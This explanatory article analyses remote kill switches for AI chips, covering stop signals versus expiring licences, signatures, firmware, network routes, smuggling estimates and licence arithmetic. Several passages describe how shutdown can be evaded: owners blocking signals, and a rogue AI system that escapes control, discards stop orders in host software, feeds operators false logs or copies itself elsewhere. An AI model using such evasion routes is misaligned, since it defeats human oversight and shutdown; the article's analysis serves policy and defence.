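# Remote kill switches for AI chips: network access, tampering and control of the keys

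## What a remote kill switch for AI chips is and what it needs to work

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. The best known are the data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) made by Nvidia, the American company that leads the market. A remote kill switch is any mechanism that lets someone remotely stop such a chip from working after a buyer has installed it. The idea appeals to people who want to enforce export controls on chips, limit AI development by treaty, or be able to halt a dangerous AI system in an emergency.

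A remote kill switch for AI chips can use either a stop signal or an expiring licence. With a stop signal, the chip keeps running unless it receives a message telling it to halt. With an expiring licence, the chip stops when the licence runs out unless it has received a new one. The authoriser is whoever signs the signals or licences, which could be a regulator, the chip's manufacturer or several governments acting together.

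### Where an AI chip sits

A data-centre GPU has no radio of its own, unlike a mobile phone, whose radio lets its maker or network reach it almost anywhere. The GPU sits inside a server and takes its work from the host processor, an ordinary CPU that runs the operating system. Its other fast links mostly connect it to neighbouring GPUs, so that many chips can share one computation. The largest AI developers typically use more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

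An outside authoriser's order to stop the chip therefore normally has to pass through the building's firewall, the network switches, the server's network card and the software on the host processor before it reaches the GPU. The chip's owner buys, configures and can unplug every one of these.

### Other things people call a kill switch

"Kill switch" is a loose term in AI policy. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried to clarify it in November 2026 in *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026). They start from industrial safety, where automatic systems halt a refinery or chemical plant under hazardous conditions, and then sort AI shutdowns by "intervention level", from hardware and physical infrastructure up to software and communications networks. Each level has an "intervention owner", the party with the technical control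 to carry out the shutdown, who may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. Each level also allows narrow or broad actions. A network operator can block one address or many, and an infrastructure operator can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre.

Many of the AI shutoffs in the news happen in software. In 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most capable models. Lawfare says the order has since been reversed. Anthropic didn't need a mechanism in the chips to comply, because it ran the service and could close the accounts itself. Commercial products work similarly. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes one from Salesforce's MuleSoft that blocks the credentials an AI agent needs, for a single request or for a whole company account.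 Neither measure affects someone who runs a copied model on their own chips.

Cutting the electricity stops chips regardless of who owns them or what software they run, but it also stops everything else in the building. The authority has to know which building the chips are in and have some power over it. A government can usually meet both conditions in its own country, but this is much harder when the chips have gone missing abroad.

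Location verification is easier to confuse with a kill switch, because the same agencies want both. It checks roughly where a chip is, for example from the travel time of signals, and reports the result, but the chip keeps working wherever it is. Nvidia has a tool for this called Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026 it announced that "neocloud" providers outside the United States, which rent out AI computing, would have to use the tool, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (IANS, 2026) reports that the tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for audits by the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. It already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to *엔비디아, 中 AI칩 우회로 차단* by the Korean reporter Park Ji-eun (박지은, 2026). O'Gara and colleagues imagine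 combining location checks with a kill switch, so that chips reliably reported to be in an export-controlled country could then be deactivated, though the deactivation would need a separate mechanism.

A remote kill switch inside a chip is unusual because whoever authorises its use has neither the chip nor the building that houses it, and the people who have both may not want the chip to stop. By contrast, Anthropic closes accounts on its own service, and a data-centre manager cuts power to a site they run.

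### Who wants one, and why

The most immediate motive for a kill switch is to enforce export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but it has much less control over a chip once it has changed hands. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to a Senate committee that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had complied with the rules. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, also reports that lawmakers are worried about intermediaries in Southeast Asia. If an authoriser could disable a diverted chip, the smuggler would be left with expensive hardware that didn't work, and that prospect might deter smuggling. The same lawmakers worry about Chinese companies renting computing power remotely. A kill switch is poorly suited to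 preventing that, because the chip it would disable may be in lawful hands and also doing work for other customers.

A more distant use of kill switches is in treaties. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill switches and limits on the connections between chips among the controls that data centres might face under a halt to AI development. O'Gara and colleagues argue that a government is more willing to hold back if it is confident that its rivals are doing the same, and that hardware that needs permission to run could provide some of that confidence. This only works if a rival cannot secretly remove the mechanism, so the hardware must resist tampering much better under a treaty than under a domestic rule.

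A government might also want to use a kill switch in an emergency. Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) gives the example of a leading laboratory discovering that a typical way of developing AI produces power-seeking systems able to develop biological weapons. The government might then want to stop large numbers of chips at once, including those of companies that had done nothing wrong. Interest in emergency powers grew in 2026 after AI agents escaped their intended controls and together compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. DW describes a proposal in Congress that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model. Such an order depends on the company being willing and able to carry it out.

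Each purpose needs a different kind of switch. An export-control agency could take weeks to disable a few hundred smuggled chips and still consider that a success. In an emergency, a shutdown that takes weeks could be useless, and the dangerous system might keep running if even a few thousand chips were missed.

### The proposals of 2024 and what exists now

The idea took much of its current form in several reports from early 2024. *Secure, Governable Chips*, published that January by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip its central proposal. The module would check that the chip had valid, up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. If either check failed, it would block the chip from operating. CNAS proposed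 introducing the system in stages, beginning with firmware updates on exported chips, then making chips tamper-evident so that inspectors could see signs of interference, and only later trying to make them tamper-proof. It estimated that the technical work would take leading firms 18 months to four years.

RAND, another American research institute, described a related scheme called "offline licensing", in which a GPU drops to 1% of its computing performance when its licence expires. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the RAND report compared this scheme with Intel On Demand, under which customers buy licences to unlock features of a processor.

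*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., February 2024) outlined how such licences could "digitise" export controls. A small co-processor on the chip would hold a signed certificate, which the regulator would renew periodically, and a chip with an expired certificate would slow down or stop. The paper was much warier than CNAS. It called such technical enforcement "highly speculative", said that nobody had proved it feasible or robust, and suggested that remote enforcement might be justified only if the expected harm from AI were extremely high. Within weeks, the Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) opposed the idea, citing the cost to American chipmakers and the prospect of Washington unilaterally shutting down other people's computing clusters.

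Later work by Petrie covers the engineering in more detail. Petrie first proposed a firmware off-switch, as the fastest version to deploy. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* then proposed a design for future chips, with thousands of small security blocks that each check for authorisation independently. This design is meant to address a weakness in the firmware version, which a skilled physical attack on a single point might be enough to defeat.

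None of this amounts to a switch that anyone can use today. In the summer of 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that somebody could track its H20 chips and turn them off remotely, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any such "backdoor" (Fortune, 2025). Soon afterwards, Nvidia's blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* said that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches". Both denials come from Nvidia itself, which has an obvious interest in reassuring its buyers.

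Ansari grades 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires research and development, and speculative. Off-switches built into the hardware and remote disablement through licences are both graded "requires research and development", which means they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Ansari grades the political prospects of remote disablement separately, as "speculative", because many states would refuse to give another country the power to disable their computers. Software-based location tracking rates higher, as near-term. By the end of 2026, Nvidia had a location tool running on a six-figure number of GPUs and said that none of its GPUs had a kill switch.

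### Signatures, keys and firmware

Nearly every proposal uses digital signatures to check whether an order is genuine. The authoriser generates two linked numbers, a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key. It combines the private key with a message, such as "chip 4471 may run until Friday", to produce a signature, another number, which is sent with the message. Anyone who has the public key can check that the signature fits that exact message. If someone changes Friday to Saturday, the check fails, and the public key doesn't help them make a new signature that would pass.

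The two keys are linked by arithmetic that is easy in only one direction. In the elliptic-curve schemes that Petrie's design uses, the private key is a large random number *d*, and the public key is *Q* = *dG*, where *G* is a publicly known point on a curve and *dG* means adding *G* to itself *d* times using the curve's addition rule. A computer can calculate *Q* from *d* in a fraction of a second. The scheme is secure as long as nobody can calculate *d* from *Q* in a useful amount of time.

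A chip that only checks orders needs the authoriser's public key but no secret. The key must be in memory that the chip's owner cannot rewrite, because an owner who could put in a different public key would become the authoriser. Location verification also requires a private key on the chip, which the chip uses to sign its replies. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an owner who read that private key could load it onto a second chip somewhere else and have that chip reply instead.

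A valid signature shows who wrote a message and that nobody has changed it, but not that the message is new. Somebody could record last month's genuine permission and replay it. One remedy is for the chip to generate a random number that is used only once, called a nonce, and accept only a signed reply that contains it. A signature also can't ensure that a message arrives, because a firewall can block a signed order.

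Firmware is the low-level software stored on a device that controls how its hardware operates. It is the quickest place to put a kill switch, because a manufacturer can send new firmware to chips already in use, whereas a change to the circuits has to wait for a new generation of chips. Many devices protect their firmware with secure boot. At start-up, the device checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware and does not run if the check fails. Nvidia's H100 does this, starting from keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip at manufacture. So today's hardware already has the basic function of a kill switch, which is to keep a chip from working when a signature is missing. Secure boot usually protects a device's owner from outsiders, but a kill switch would have to work even when the owner tries to disable it.

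### Four conditions

A remote halt works only if all of the following are true.

1. The order reaches the chip. With an expiring licence, the equivalent is that the authoriser can keep renewals from reaching it.
2. The chip obeys, even though its owner has physical possession of it and may have tampered with it.
3. Only the intended authoriser can give the order.
4. The chips that the authoriser wants to stop contain the mechanism.

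A chip that should stop will keep running if the order gets lost, if the chip doesn't respond to it, or if the chip never had the mechanism. An order from an impostor stops chips that should be running, possibly a great many of them. Sastry and colleagues warn that this kind of abuse could cause large financial losses and, in some scenarios, endanger human life. A kill switch works better when orders get through more reliably and more chips respond to them, but this also increases the damage a stolen key can do.

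The condition about which chips contain the mechanism may be the slowest to meet. Ansari cites an estimate that, once development is finished, sufficiently wide deployment would take another four years. Meanwhile, manufacturers keep selling chips without it. A firmware update could add the mechanism to some existing chips, but someone has to install it, and owners with something to hide have good reason not to.

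### Four cases

How hard these conditions are to meet depends heavily on who holds the chip. O'Gara and colleagues use three categories from the CNAS report. In a "minimally adversarial" setting, attackers spend little and very much want to avoid discovery. In a "covertly adversarial" setting, they will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid discovery. In an "openly adversarial" setting, they will spend a great deal and do not care whether they are discovered.

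A cooperating data centre is one of the easier cases. Its operator intends to obey a lawful order, keeps the network path open and has a reputation to lose, so a telephone call would often be enough to stop the chips. A kill switch could still stop them faster, or let the operator prove to others that they had stopped. The operator would probably worry most about a false alarm that ruins weeks of work.

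A smuggler's cluster is harder to shut down remotely. The smuggler has bought restricted chips through intermediaries and set them up somewhere the authoriser does not know about, and can keep the machines off the internet and take plenty of time to tamper with them. Smugglers fit the "covert" category awkwardly, because they want to hide the chips but have no need to hide the tampering. They don't expect an inspection, so a tamper-evident seal does not deter them.

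A hostile state has specialist laboratories and its own networks, and it can forbid companies on its territory from obeying a foreign order. It may also defeat the kill switch openly.

The last case is an AI system that has taken control of the servers it runs on. This case does not fit the three-way division well, because that division assumes human attackers. The building's operator is on the authoriser's side and would willingly shut everything down, but may not know what has happened. Feldgoise and colleagues expect that stopping an agent that has escaped without its deployer noticing may take a combination of broader shutdowns. The system controls the host software, and so the last part of the path by which commands reach the chip. But it probably cannot open a chip's casing or probe its circuits unless it finds people to do it, so a switch that a state laboratory could defeat might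 still work against it. Cutting the power would also work if the system ran in one place, but as Axios points out, a highly capable system runs across many computers. Sastry and colleagues also include misaligned AI systems, alongside human attackers, among those that might use a remote disabling mechanism against other people's computers.

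## Why a stop signal may never reach the chip

If an authoriser signs a message telling a chip to stop and sends it over the internet, most of the message's route runs through equipment that belongs to the chip's owner.

### From the authoriser to the chip

To send a stop signal, the authoriser has to know at least whose network the chip is on, because a GPU has no internet address of its own. The server around it often has only a private address that works inside the building. Internet carriers then have to deliver the signal to that network, possibly across a border where a government filters traffic.

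The owner's network usually sits behind a firewall, which admits or blocks traffic according to rules the owner writes. Firewalls commonly block connections started from outside and let in only replies to requests from inside. An unexpected stop signal would therefore fail at many ordinary sites, even if their managers had never heard of it. A designer could get around this by having each server regularly check with the authoriser for orders. But the owner can block those requests with a single rule, and a chip that halts only when it receives a stop order will then keep running.

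Large sites usually have a separate management network, which staff use to restart servers and update their firmware remotely. It connects to a small controller on each server's main board that works even when the operating system has crashed, so it would be a good route for a stop signal. Careful operators keep this network off the internet, because an intruder on it could take over every machine. A stop signal could instead travel over the ordinary data network to the server's network card, but the owner can close either route by unplugging a cable.

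Inside the server, the operating system on the host processor receives the message and must pass it to the driver, the program it uses to send work to the GPU. Nvidia writes the driver for its chips, but the owner decides which version to install and when. If the software that listens for stop signals is missing, the message does not reach the chip. In a cloud data centre, the provider and the customer share control of this stage, because the provider owns the hardware but a customer who rents a whole server usually runs their own operating system on it. The chip's firmware can check the signature only after the driver passes on the message.

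### The owner controls the channel

The case against stop signals has three premises:

1. A stop signal has no effect until information arrives at the chip, and the chip keeps running until then.
2. The owner controls every route by which information reaches the chip.
3. The owner can close those routes to the signal and still let in whatever the chip's work requires.

It follows that an owner who does not want the chip to stop can keep it running.

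*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that would check everything going in and out. The design is far more secure than anything on sale, and the enclosure is meant to withstand attacks by states. Yet the paper says that the owner could still block a stop signal, because the owner "ultimately controls what information reaches" the device.

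Petrie's later paper, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, claims more narrowly that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips that are in unknown locations, physically shielded and disconnected from the internet. The two papers share a lead author, so neither independently confirms the other. Both propose that a chip's permission to operate should expire unless the authoriser renews it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) says this can work even at air-gapped sites.

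The premise that a stop signal must arrive is true by definition. The other two premises are engineering claims, and there are several ways to try to get around them.

### Radio and satellite receivers

If every chip had its own radio receiver, a stop signal could bypass the owner's firewall, host processor and driver. The authoriser wouldn't need the chip's address, since a broadcast reaches every receiver in range. *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* (2021) proposes something close to this for an emergency involving artificial superintelligence (ASI). A "Kill-ASI" signal, which could be sent by worldwide radio broadcast or over the internet, would reset IT devices everywhere. The proposal also includes a local dead man's switch that acts when a regular "All-OK" message doesn't arrive.

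Metal blocks radio signals. A closed conductive enclosure, known as a Faraday cage, keeps radio waves out, and data-centre chips already sit in metal cases inside metal racks. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) is a security blog post about China's complaint over the H20, and one reader commented there that racks and the rooms around them often act as shields unintentionally. Satellite signals are especially weak when they reach the ground, which is why satellite navigation often fails indoors. A receiver would probably need an antenna outside the server, where the owner could remove or cover it.

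An owner could also deliberately block a stop signal by putting the chips in a Faraday cage. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) already suggests using such cages to help inspectors enforce a treaty, by placing them around groups of chips so that a hidden radio can't link them together for a banned training run.

A designer could make the chip stop working whenever it no longer received the broadcast, so that shielding the chip would disable it. But this design would be an expiring licence delivered by radio, because the chip would stop when a message was missing rather than when a stop signal arrived.

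### Hidden commands and software updates

A chip's owner has to let some data into it, and can filter out only what they recognise. In principle, the chip could contain circuits that watch for a secret pattern, and the authoriser could plant that pattern in web pages that AI developers are likely to collect as training data.

This would be very hard to make dependable. Before web pages reach a chip, developers' software cleans the text, converts it into numbers called tokens and shuffles it into batches, so the pattern would have to survive changes that the authoriser could not predict. A trigger loose enough to survive them might also go off by accident in innocent owners' chips. The mechanism would also have to stay secret from every buyer, including those with laboratories that can take a chip apart layer by layer and look for unexplained circuits. A regulator acting under a public law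 could hardly keep such a secret, since buyers would learn from the law what to look for.

Software updates are a more practical way to deliver a stop signal. Owners want new drivers and firmware because they fix security holes and improve performance. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggested using firmware updates to deliver policy changes to chips, and a manufacturer could put a stop order for particular chips into the next update. But the owner can delay the update, try it on one machine, and keep the old version on the rest if that machine stops.

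Petrie and colleagues recognise this problem in their own design, in which governments could change the rules by sending updates. They propose that the security processor block the chip unless it installs an update regularly, perhaps every three months. That would make updates hard to refuse, but here too the chip would stop because it had missed an update rather than because it had received a stop signal.

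### Surprise

A better answer to the argument is that an unexpected stop order might get through to the chips in a connected data centre before the owner has blocked the signal. One order could be enough if it stopped the chip permanently, for example by making it burn out tiny internal fuses. Petrie and colleagues consider using fuses this way against tampering, but they would deliberately make the response impossible to trigger remotely.

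Once some chips had stopped, other owners would hear about it and disconnect theirs, so the authoriser would need to reach all its targets at nearly the same time. That might suit an emergency in which a government wanted to stop every chip it could. It suits export enforcement much less well, because investigators find smuggled chips a few at a time and each shutdown would warn the smugglers they had not yet found. Some owners are already wary, as China's complaint about the H20 shows.

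The argument that a stop signal may never reach the chip is about what a determined owner can do. Careless owners may do much less, so an authoriser could reasonably expect a first signal, sent without warning, to stop some unwilling owners' chips, but could not know in advance which ones.

### What silence means

If the authoriser sends a stop order and gets no reply, it can't tell whether the chip has stopped. A firewall may have discarded the order, leaving the chip still training a model. The chip may have halted but its reply got lost, or the server may have been switched off for repairs a week earlier.

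Signed receipts would help somewhat. A chip with its own private key could confirm that it was halting by signing a reply that included a nonce from the authoriser. A valid receipt would be good evidence that the chip was halting, as long as nobody had copied its key. But if an authoriser ordered 10,000 chips to stop and got 9,700 receipts, it could not tell from the missing receipts alone whether the other 300 chips were broken, in storage, or the cluster that prompted the order.

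The authoriser would then need evidence from outside the chip. Feldgoise and colleagues want officials who issue a shutdown order to explain, among other things, how anyone will verify the result. One possible source of evidence is coarse power monitoring, which Ansari rates as deployable now because large sites already have meters. Ansari also notes that infrared imaging can reveal the heat from undeclared data centres. However, power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring raises false alarms.

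Checking that chips have stopped is easier than identifying what work they are doing, because a site that stops thousands of chips should use much less power within minutes. The drop may be hard to see if the order covers only a few of the chips in a busy building. A low reading on the grid connection also does not prove that the chips have stopped. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. All of these checks require the authoriser to know which building to watch.

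### Why honest sites go offline

Some legitimate operators air-gap their computers, which means keeping them disconnected from outside networks, so an authoriser cannot assume that a disconnected chip is a sign of evasion. Military and intelligence agencies do this to protect classified work. An AI developer might do it to protect a model's weights, the numbers set during its training, because a thief who copies the weights has the model.

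Operators of such sites worry about even very small channels. Petrie's off-switch design would send out about 10 kilobytes when requesting a new licence, and *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* acknowledges that operators of air-gapped data centres might object because the channel could leak data. Governments have encouraged this caution. Petrie and colleagues describe an American export framework from January 2025 that would have required some overseas data centres to restrict access to controlled model weights to a "narrow, well-defined API", a tightly limited software interface. A rule that treated disconnection as suspicious would therefore penalise operators for following good security advice.

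Disconnection is also less of a sacrifice than it sounds. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* includes figures that show why, using Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. The calculation assumes groups, or "pods", of 128 H100 chips. After each batch of text, which takes about 6.2 seconds to process, the pods have to share their proposed corrections to the model. At two bytes per parameter, each pod sends and receives:

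405 billion × 2 bytes ÷ 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 gigabytes per second.

This flow normally stays inside the data centre. The training text arrives at only about 45 kilobytes per second for each pod of 128 chips. That is less than 4 gigabytes a day, which would fit on a cheap memory stick. Staff could therefore carry the whole training set into an air-gapped building on a few disks, and training could then continue for months without a connection.

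The owner's employees could also use the finished model inside the building, for purposes such as research or military planning. A service for outside customers needs a link to carry questions in and answers out, but that link can be very narrow. The same source puts the incoming text for a pod answering users at about 85 kilobytes per second, on deliberately high assumptions. An owner could send this text through a gateway that forwarded customers' words and discarded everything else, so even a public chatbot could run without giving a stop signal a path to the chips.

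The premise that owners can filter selectively is therefore well supported. A government can still stop a company that sells to the public more easily than a hidden laboratory, but mainly because the company has a name, an address and a bank account, which expose it to ordinary legal pressure.

### Chips in unknown places

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* states that authorities must know where AI hardware is before they can inspect it or shut it down. A stop signal might still reach a chip in an unknown place if its server regularly checked for one. Otherwise, the authoriser would not know which network to send the signal to or which building to inspect afterwards.

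Smuggling into China has probably put a great many chips in this position. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an article that CSET published in October 2026, cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The article does not say whose estimate this is, and two published figures come close:

| Estimate for 2024 and 2025 | Physical chips | H100-equivalents |
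|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 466,000 (211,000 to 1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1,593,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 378,000 (191,000 to 1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |

Both rows come from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which compares its own results with those of ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. The ranges are 90% intervals. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines an H100-equivalent as a measure of computing power, calculated by dividing a chip's peak speed by that of an H100, so one newer chip can count as several. ChinaTalk's 452,000 is closer to "over 450,000", but it doesn't count physical chips. Tavenner's article refers to chips and mentions Epoch AI's modelling, so Epoch AI's 466,000 is the likelier source.

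Epoch AI combined two calculations to make its estimate, giving more weight to the first. In the first, it added up the chips alleged to have been diverted or gone missing, about 157,000 in all, and adjusted the total for doubtful claims and undetected smuggling. In the second, it multiplied the likely number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell.

Both methods involve a good deal of guesswork. Epoch AI's central assumption is that investigators and journalists detect about 25% of diversion, a figure it chose partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it allows for anything from 10% to 80%. Two cases account for more than four-fifths of the allegedly diverted chips. One involves servers made by Supermicro, and the other involves chips apparently missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company.

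The estimates are also not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gave a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024 alone. ChinaTalk started from that work, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its method for estimating the grey market. The true total could easily be half of 450,000 or twice as much, though even the bottom of Epoch AI's range is more than 200,000 chips.

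Official records may not show where such chips went. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said the American export-control bureau had no reliable way of knowing where chips end up after export. Smugglers can also deceive inspectors. In written testimony to the House science committee, Gregory Allen cites an investigation by The Information, a technology news site, which found that smugglers had copied serial numbers from servers already in China and attached them to other machines before inspectors arrived. Location verification could produce more leads, although CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* warns that it has significant shortcomings.

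### Where a stop signal still works

A hostile state can block a stop signal more completely than any other actor. It can filter the authoriser's messages at its borders, order companies to disconnect their servers and run its most important systems on separate networks. It can do all this without finding the switch inside the chip or understanding how it works. A surprise signal might stop some commercial data centres in its territory, but probably not its air-gapped military sites.

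Smugglers can also keep chips offline, but their buyers may be less careful. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, and one seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. Some of these buyers are probably ordinary businesses with servers connected to the internet. A stop signal could reach a few of them the first time, if their servers ran the necessary software and checked for commands. After that, sellers would have a strong reason to supply servers that did not.

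When an AI system has taken over its servers, the building's owner wants the stop signal to arrive, but the system could discard it in the host software. The system may not be able to unplug a cable, though, and it would lose most of its influence on the outside world if it cut its own connection. A stop signal would have a better chance if it bypassed the host software, for example through the management network. Petrie and colleagues suggest another route for early versions of their design, in which a custom network card would act as the security processor for a whole server, so it could handle an order before the order reached the host software.

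These routes fail if the AI system has compromised them too. Colgan and colleagues warn that it might take over the computer systems that carry the shutdown order, or feed its operators false monitoring data so that they see no reason to send one. In their example, an agent running on rented servers supplies false logs for several weeks while it breaks into hospitals and utilities. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* also raises the possibility that copies might run on personal computers, which a switch in data-centre chips would not shut down.

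A stop signal works best at a data centre that cooperates, although a telephone call would often be enough there. Even at an air-gapped site, staff can carry the order inside or switch the machines off. The signal would be most useful when an order covered many sites at once, or when an operator had agreed to it in advance but nobody was available to act, such as at night.

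## Licences that expire unless renewed

An expiring licence avoids the problem of the blocked stop signal because the chip needs renewals to keep running. If the owner unplugs the network cable, the chip stops when its current licence runs out. The owner still controls every route into the chip, but now has a strong reason to let the authoriser's messages through.

The authoriser can halt a chip by not renewing its licence. It doesn't have to find the chip or get past a firewall, but it must ensure that no valid renewal reaches the chip from anywhere else.

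### The licence cycle

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* sets out the cycle in detail. Each of the thousands of security blocks on the chip goes through the same steps independently:

1. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce from the unpredictable behaviour of a tiny oscillating circuit.
2. A controller on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks and passes them to the owner, who sends them to the authoriser as a request.
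3. If the authoriser approves, it signs each nonce with its private key. The signed reply is the licence.
4. The owner returns the licences, and the controller delivers each one to the right block.
5. The block checks the signature against the authoriser's public key, which the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit.
6. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its usage allowance, a number that it stores.
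7. The allowance falls by one with each operation the block performs. At zero, the block stops doing its share of the chip's work.

Each block has to perform a task essential to the chip, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right depending on the first digit of an address. Once enough blocks stop, the chip's calculations come out wrong. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, mostly for checking signatures, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of a chip with 80 billion transistors, such as the H100.

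The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. A chip that restarts can do no work until it gets a new licence, even if it had days left when it lost power.

### Why the owner can carry the messages

The design lets the owner carry every message, even though the owner may want to cheat. This is safe because the owner can gain little by interfering. Changing a licence breaks its signature, and an old licence or one for a different block has the wrong nonce. Throwing a licence away only stops the owner's own chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* therefore treats everything outside the blocks as untrusted, including the controller that collects the nonces.

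The messages can also travel by any means. At an air-gapped site, a technician could copy the nonces onto a storage device, take it to a connected computer and bring back the licences. A two-day delay wouldn't matter as long as the chip had enough allowance to keep running in the meantime.

With expiring licences, smugglers and hostile states can't evade control just by keeping chips offline, as they could with a stop signal. An offline chip still stops when its allowance runs out. To keep it running, the owner would have to break the lock, steal the authoriser's key or obtain licences by deception.

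### The chance of a repeated nonce

If a block ever generated a nonce that the authoriser had already signed, the old licence would work again. A random nonce doesn't identify a chip, so an attacker could look for a match among all the licences ever issued under the same key.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* estimates that there would be about 36 trillion such licences, for a million chips whose blocks each renew twice a day for five years. The footnote with this calculation gives 1,000 blocks per chip, but that would produce only 3.65 trillion licences. The total is right for 10,000 blocks per chip, the number that the paper uses to estimate chip area:

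10,000 blocks × 1,000,000 chips × 2 licences a day × 1,825 days = 3.65 × 10¹³ licences.

A 128-bit nonce has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The chance that a new nonce matches an old one is therefore:

(3.65 × 10¹³) ÷ (3.4 × 10³⁸) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻²⁵.

This agrees with the paper's answer of about 10⁻²⁵. If an attacker had kept every licence and could make a block generate a billion nonces a second, finding one match would take about 300 million years on average, and that match would renew only one block. The chance that any two of the 36 trillion nonces are the same is higher, because there are so many pairs, but it is only about 2 in a trillion.

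These odds assume that the nonces are random. If a faulty generator kept repeating the same few values, old licences would soon work again. The paper suggests combining several sources of randomness. It also suggests that some blocks could make their nonces from a permanent identity number and a running count of licences, so no nonce would repeat.

On the same figures, renewing the licences would require the authoriser to produce 20 billion signatures a day, or about 230,000 a second, while keeping its private key safe.

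### The firmware version

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, had earlier proposed a version that needs no new circuits. The chip's firmware makes a single check instead of the thousands that the security blocks would make. Each licence is a small signed file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance in clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor's work. When the chip starts up or uses up its allowance, the firmware looks for a stored licence with the right identity number, a valid signature and a higher licence number than any it has already used. If it finds one, it records the licence number and lets the chip run; otherwise, the chip does no computing.

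Secure boot keeps the owner from replacing this firmware with a version that skips the check. The chip also needs rollback protection, because the owner might otherwise install an older version the manufacturer had signed before licensing began. Rollback protection stores the lowest firmware version the chip will accept, a number that can only go up. The chip also needs memory that the owner can't rewrite, or the owner could erase the record of a used licence and reuse the licence. Nvidia's documentation says the H100 has rollback protection, and Petrie infers that it must also have some secure memory.

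The amount of secure memory limits how short the licences can be. Petrie suggests recording each used licence in fuses that the chip can blow but not restore, and guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence takes one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses and a five-year working life needs licences that last about 18 days. Weekly licences would take about 260 fuses and daily ones about 1,800. Restarts would use up more fuses, because the chip loses the rest of its current licence each time it powers off. If there isn't enough secure memory, the firmware could send a request containing random data at each start-up, much as the later circuit design does.

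Petrie estimated that a basic version would take three months to develop, and that existing chips could have licensing within a year. The changes would probably be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because those limits had to detect a particular kind of work, while a licence only has to turn the chip on or off. But this doesn't seem to have happened. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* that Nvidia's latest measures still rely on location checks, now backed by on-site inspections.

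*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* rates licensing through firmware as easy to introduce but weak against tampering. Licensing through circuits is slower to introduce but harder to tamper with, because an attacker would have to defeat most of its thousands of checks to use one chip.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

A chip doesn't have to stop completely when its licence expires. RAND's fallback to 1% of normal performance would prevent the training of a large model almost as well as a halt, because a 90-day training run would take almost 25 years. It would also be less disruptive for an honest owner, who could still run tests on the machine and save unfinished work.

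The remaining 1% can still be useful. 100,000 expired chips would have as much computing power as 1,000 working ones. If everything on the chip slowed equally, a chatbot answer that normally took ten seconds would take about 17 minutes. That would ruin a commercial service, but it might be fast enough for an AI system trying to copy itself elsewhere. A slowdown is therefore better suited to export controls than to an emergency.

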